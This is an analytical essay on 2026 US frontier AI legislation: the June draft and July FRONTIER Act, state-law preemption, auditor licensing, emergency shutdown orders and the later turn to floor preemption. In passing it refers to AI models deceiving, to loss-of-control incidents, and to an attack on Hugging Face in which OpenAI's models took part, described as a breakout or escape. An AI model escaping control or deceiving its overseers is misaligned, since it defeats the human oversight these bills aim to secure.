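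The auditors would apply a standard that techno-optimists could like. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion precaution that halved the chance of catastrophe would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, but the standard does not clearly require it because the model passes without it. SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard would have been more likely to require the precaution.

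In return, for three years states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They would keep their general laws, the common law of torts, and laws about how people use or deploy AI. Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal disclosure and audit duties would also expire after three years, whereas the official summary applies the time limit only to preemption. Under the summary's version, safety advocates would gain permanent federal rules in exchange for a temporary limit on state power, but under Broadband Breakfast's version they would gain nothing permanent unless Congress acted again.

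### The dispute over "specifically regulating"

Some commentators thought the ban would reach only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and similar laws. The Washington Examiner said it would not override even those. Bullock thought both readings were too narrow. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. No existing federal preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating", so it was unclear how courts would interpret them.

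Bullock compared the draft's wording with other phrases that courts have interpreted. A federal law that displaces every state law "relating to" a subject has a very broad effect. The CAN-SPAM Act, which covers unsolicited email, displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject, so a court looks at what the state law says on its face. He expected courts to read the draft's wording as falling between these two and to ask what a state law does in practice.

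His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban as it applied to slaughterhouses, because it in effect ordered them how to operate. Otherwise, any state could have evaded preemption by rewriting a rule about slaughter as a rule about sales.

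A chatbot law could fail in the same way. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act places its duties on chatbot operators, but if an operator can comply only by having the model trained differently, a court might decide that the law really regulates development. Bullock was unsure about such laws, but he thought the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's weaker replacement for its AI Act.

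He was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. He expected AI's risks to become harder to deny, so that states would pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that had been politically impossible in 2026. The draft would block those laws just as voters became willing to act. He also feared that Congress, which finds it much harder than the states to pass AI laws, would leave the 2026 framework in place long after it had become inadequate. The three-year limit partly addresses this fear, since states would regain their powers without action by Congress. But three years is a long time in AI, and he had already said that the same period in Ball's bill might be too long.

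Bullock therefore judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative" if Congress passed it as written. He wanted one-to-one preemption, in which federal law overrides only the kinds of state law for which it provides an equivalent. Congress would replace state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports with stronger federal ones, and leave all other state laws alone. He wrote that if the sponsors believed their clause already did this, they could gain a lot of support by saying so in an amendment. He expected that an overwhelming majority of safety advocates, and some child-safety groups, would then drop their opposition.

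One-to-one preemption has a political advantage as well as a legal one. The June draft threatened state child-safety laws without offering federal replacements, which gave child-safety advocates, a popular constituency, a reason to oppose a bill mainly about other issues. But narrow preemption also gives accelerationists less, because it would replace three sets of frontier rules that are already quite similar with one, and leave state laws on chatbots, hiring and much else in place.

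### Why Bullock wanted a federal agency

A safety advocate could reasonably ask what the federal version would add, since the three state laws already required most of these disclosures. Bullock argued that Congress should start building a federal agency before an emergency. He thought AI might have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, or perhaps two, and would then need close regulation. In his view, the federal government would have to do this work because states lack the staff and constitutional authority to run a complicated security programme, and an agency could not learn to do it in a few months.

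He thought the draft's most useful power, though the least exciting, was the Commerce Department's authority to write detailed rules, including minimum standards for the safety frameworks that companies publish. Federal officials could therefore require companies to strengthen thin frameworks, which California cannot do. CAISI could also write rules about auditors' conflicts of interest and withdraw the licences of bad auditors.

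On 12 June, a week after the draft's release, the administration used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock did not claim to know whether the danger justified this. He objected that officials had improvised a licensing system from laws meant for other purposes, with no due process for the company. A libertarian who opposes licensing has reason to dislike such a system even more than a statute with written limits.

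The case for capacity depends on who runs the agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical about AI safety, and a hostile secretary could write weak rules or none. Bullock replied that if Congress had already created the powers, a later official could use them, or the same one could after another scare. He also found two gaps in the draft. If an auditor reported that a company's precautions were inadequate, it was unclear what the company then had to do. The draft also protected employees who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported other dangers. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both gaps.

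### Reactions to the June draft

Opposition came from several camps. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said his group appreciated the attempt but wanted the states to keep leading, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Her criticism is fair for those three subjects, for which the draft offered almost no substitute, but it leaves out the draft's audits and new agency. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", and Bullock asked which other bill did.

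On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. In their letter, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, they predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. This was close to Bullock's legal argument. The risk of lawsuits matters even if courts would eventually have saved most state laws, because a state may not want to pay for years of litigation. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had helped to defeat, signed the letter. In Massachusetts, legislators told Trahan that her plan could weaken the state's privacy protections.

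The account of Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements against Trahan comes from Leicht, who favoured the kind of combination the group was attacking. The group's position was less absolute than the advertisements might suggest. When the sponsors revised the bill in July, its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) acknowledged progress but did not endorse the revised bill.

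Industry was more welcoming to the draft. The trade association TechNet called it a "constructive starting point" and said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national-security risks. But the Washington Examiner reported that some in industry objected, as did labour and civil-society groups.

The draft gave libertarians an awkward choice. It included a pause in state laws on AI development, which R Street had wanted since 2024, and a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech. But it also created a licensing system for auditors and a regulator with wide power to write rules, both of which libertarians had warned would favour large companies. Even those who shared the worry of TechFreedom's Andy Jung that delay would entrench the state laws might have considered this a large concession.

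### The FRONTIER Act of July

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, a shorter bill without the draft's sections on schools, jobs and fraud. The table compares it with the June draft and Trahan's 19 November outline. Details of the July version come mainly from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), and those of the November version from Broadband Breakfast and Lau and colleagues.

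| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | No change reported |
| Outside checks | Licensed IVO every six months | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; continuing IVO assessment for the very largest | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
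| Incident reports | Include loss of control and any failure of safeguards | Include loss of control, actual catastrophic harm and some deception by models | Expanded |
| Power to stop a model | None listed | Temporary emergency orders | No change reported |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year | New under secretary of commerce; no sum listed | No change reported |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal AI law | No section listed | No change reported |
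| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" AI development | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only those weaker than the federal law |
| Time limit on preemption | Three years | None listed | None reported |

The July preemption clause is close to what Bullock had asked for. It covers three subjects, each of which has a federal counterpart, and it expressly preserves laws that protect minors. It appears to reach existing state laws despite using the word "new", because Trahan's summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. States would lose far fewer laws than under the June draft, but the preemption apparently has no end date.

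The bill also gained a provision allowing the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

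This power would also limit the government, because federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates could support the clause because it would let the government act in an emergency, and companies could support it because it would protect them from improvised orders like the one against Fable. That protection might be incomplete, since an official could claim to be acting on some other national-security ground.

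The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also gives auditors a better reason to report problems. An IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified lack adequate safeguards, but it can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An auditor therefore has to weigh the risk of annoying one customer against the risk of losing them all. This incentive would not remove the customer's influence, but it is stronger than any in Illinois's law.

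In some respects the bill became weaker. Developers would no longer have to report the failure of a safeguard by itself. Only the very largest developers would need an IVO, and the official summary no longer lists money for the regulator, although capacity was Bullock's main reason for wanting a federal law. The bill covers only companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so it still has the gap Ball had noticed in SB 53, which leaves out companies with nothing to sell.

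The new under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This protects smaller companies from a regulator that gradually expands its reach. But the restriction is a serious weakness if researchers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, because Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

### Who supported the July version

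The sponsors collected praise from nine organisations in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some changes. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for". Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, said it was meaningfully better than the June draft but still had important problems. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to the tech right, liked its focus on a few companies and said it left the rest of the industry alone.

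This is the broadest agreement between safety advocates and techno-optimists on any binding federal proposal so far. But R Street and TechFreedom, the libertarian groups that had fought SB 1047, were not among the nine. Some of the nine promised only to keep negotiating, and Fathom, which praised the system of competing auditors, had hoped to become a certifier under California's SB 813.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies audits of AI companies, asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. The bill would give the under secretary 180 days to write the main rules, and give developers a year to publish their frameworks and undergo a first audit. If preemption began when the president signed the bill, companies could spend months free of state duties before the federal ones applied. Fathom asked for more tools to make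 companies close gaps early. The bill allows an emergency order only when catastrophe is imminent, so the government could do little about a company that is merely careless.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, made the clearest shift from opposition to support. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause was too broad, and offered to work with the sponsors on a better one. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group called the July bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. The release comes from a sponsor with an obvious interest in the story, but the changes in the text and in the group's position are both public.

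Passing the bill was another matter. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that by 9 September the House had only referred it to committees.

### Trahan turns to floor preemption

On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released an outline that replaced the July clause with floor preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state laws more protective than the federal one would still apply, and she had not published the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require companies to disclose their use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, and to have that use audited.

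Obernolte had good reason to hesitate, because he had accepted federal rules so that companies would face one set of frontier rules, and under a floor any state could add stricter ones. A floor also gives industry very little of the uniformity it wants. According to Keith, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a Washington panel on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and asked whether the country would have a harmonised approach.

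A floor also leaves courts with a difficult comparison between state and federal law. A state might require incident reports within 72 hours, where the federal law allows longer, but have weaker rules on audits. A court could compare the two laws as a whole, and the state might then lose its faster deadline, or it could compare them clause by clause. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. If Trahan's text doesn't specify this, companies will ask judges to decide.

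Democrats were moving toward a federal floor in any case. Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, had said he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he was drafting his own bill to set a floor for testing, audits and disclosure. He also wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which he wrote with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, before the session ended. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. It excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in an internal evaluation.

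The House therefore had at least two routes to a frontier AI law but had not agreed on a text. In November, Moran and two Democrats also became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members. He is one possible Republican partner if Obernolte drops out.

### Did waiting pay?

In October 2025 Leicht had advised safety advocates to settle before the midterms, while some of them expected better terms later. The main offers since the moratorium were these:

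- In July 2025 senators considered stopping states from enforcing AI laws for five years, with some exemptions and no federal safety rules in exchange.
- In October 2025 Ball proposed a permanent federal disclosure law in exchange for three years of preemption in four areas.
- In November and December 2025 Republicans sought preemption through the defence bill without publishing a text, and Trump then signed an order against state laws that put no safety duties on developers.
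- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development, again without duties on frontier risk. Its June talks with Senator Blackburn offered child-safety rules instead.
- On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan offered disclosure, audits and a funded agency for three years of preemption over AI development.
- On 23 July they added emergency orders and limited preemption to three subjects.
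- On 19 November Trahan alone offered to preserve every stricter state law.

For safety advocates, the last three are much better than anything before them. The March framework was worse than Ball's proposal, and a group that gave up waiting then would have had good reason. But anyone who accepted Ball's terms in October 2025 would have missed out on audits, a regulator that could demand better frameworks, and a power to stop a dangerous model.

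Safety advocates can claim part of the credit for the June draft. They and their allies helped defeat preemption twice in 2025, which left Obernolte needing a Democratic partner and preserved the state laws from which the sponsors borrowed their text. But Obernolte had looked for a partner for months without success, and Trahan said the Mythos model changed her mind.

The critics' strategy probably explains more of the July changes than the Hugging Face attack does. Critics such as Bullock and Public Knowledge told the sponsors what was wrong and what would win their support, and the sponsors then rewrote the preemption clause along those lines. The attack cannot explain much of that rewriting, because OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it only two days before the bill appeared. It did supply an argument for passing the bill. Houchin, for example, cited the breakout in the Office of Rep.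 Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The turn to a floor in November seems to have resulted mainly from the election. In June, Axios had predicted that if Democrats took the House, their own framework would probably displace the bipartisan one. Public First spent heavily in the campaign, but the national swing against Trump did far more to produce the Democratic majority. Safety advocates who had waited were in a position to benefit from that majority.

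Better terms also help only if they can become law. The Senate removed the 2025 moratorium even though the budget bill containing it needed only a simple majority. The July bill would need 60 votes there, and it had sponsors from both parties but no visible support from their leaders. The November outline has lost its Republican author, at least for now. To use invented numbers again, suppose the July bill was worth 10 to safety advocates and had a 20% chance of becoming law, for an expected value of 2. A floor version worth 14 would be better only if its chance were above about 14%. Nobody knows either figure, but the chance for a bill that Republicans have not agreed to could easily fall below that.

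Waiting also had drawbacks. During the summer of 2026, no federal law required a frontier developer to report an escape or let an auditor in, and the administration improvised its response to Fable. Each version of these bills kept frontier safety at the centre, so Leicht's fear that larger partners would push it out of the bargain did not come true there. He also feared that accelerationists would lose the power to deliver a deal before they offered a good one, which could still happen. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and its successor will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.
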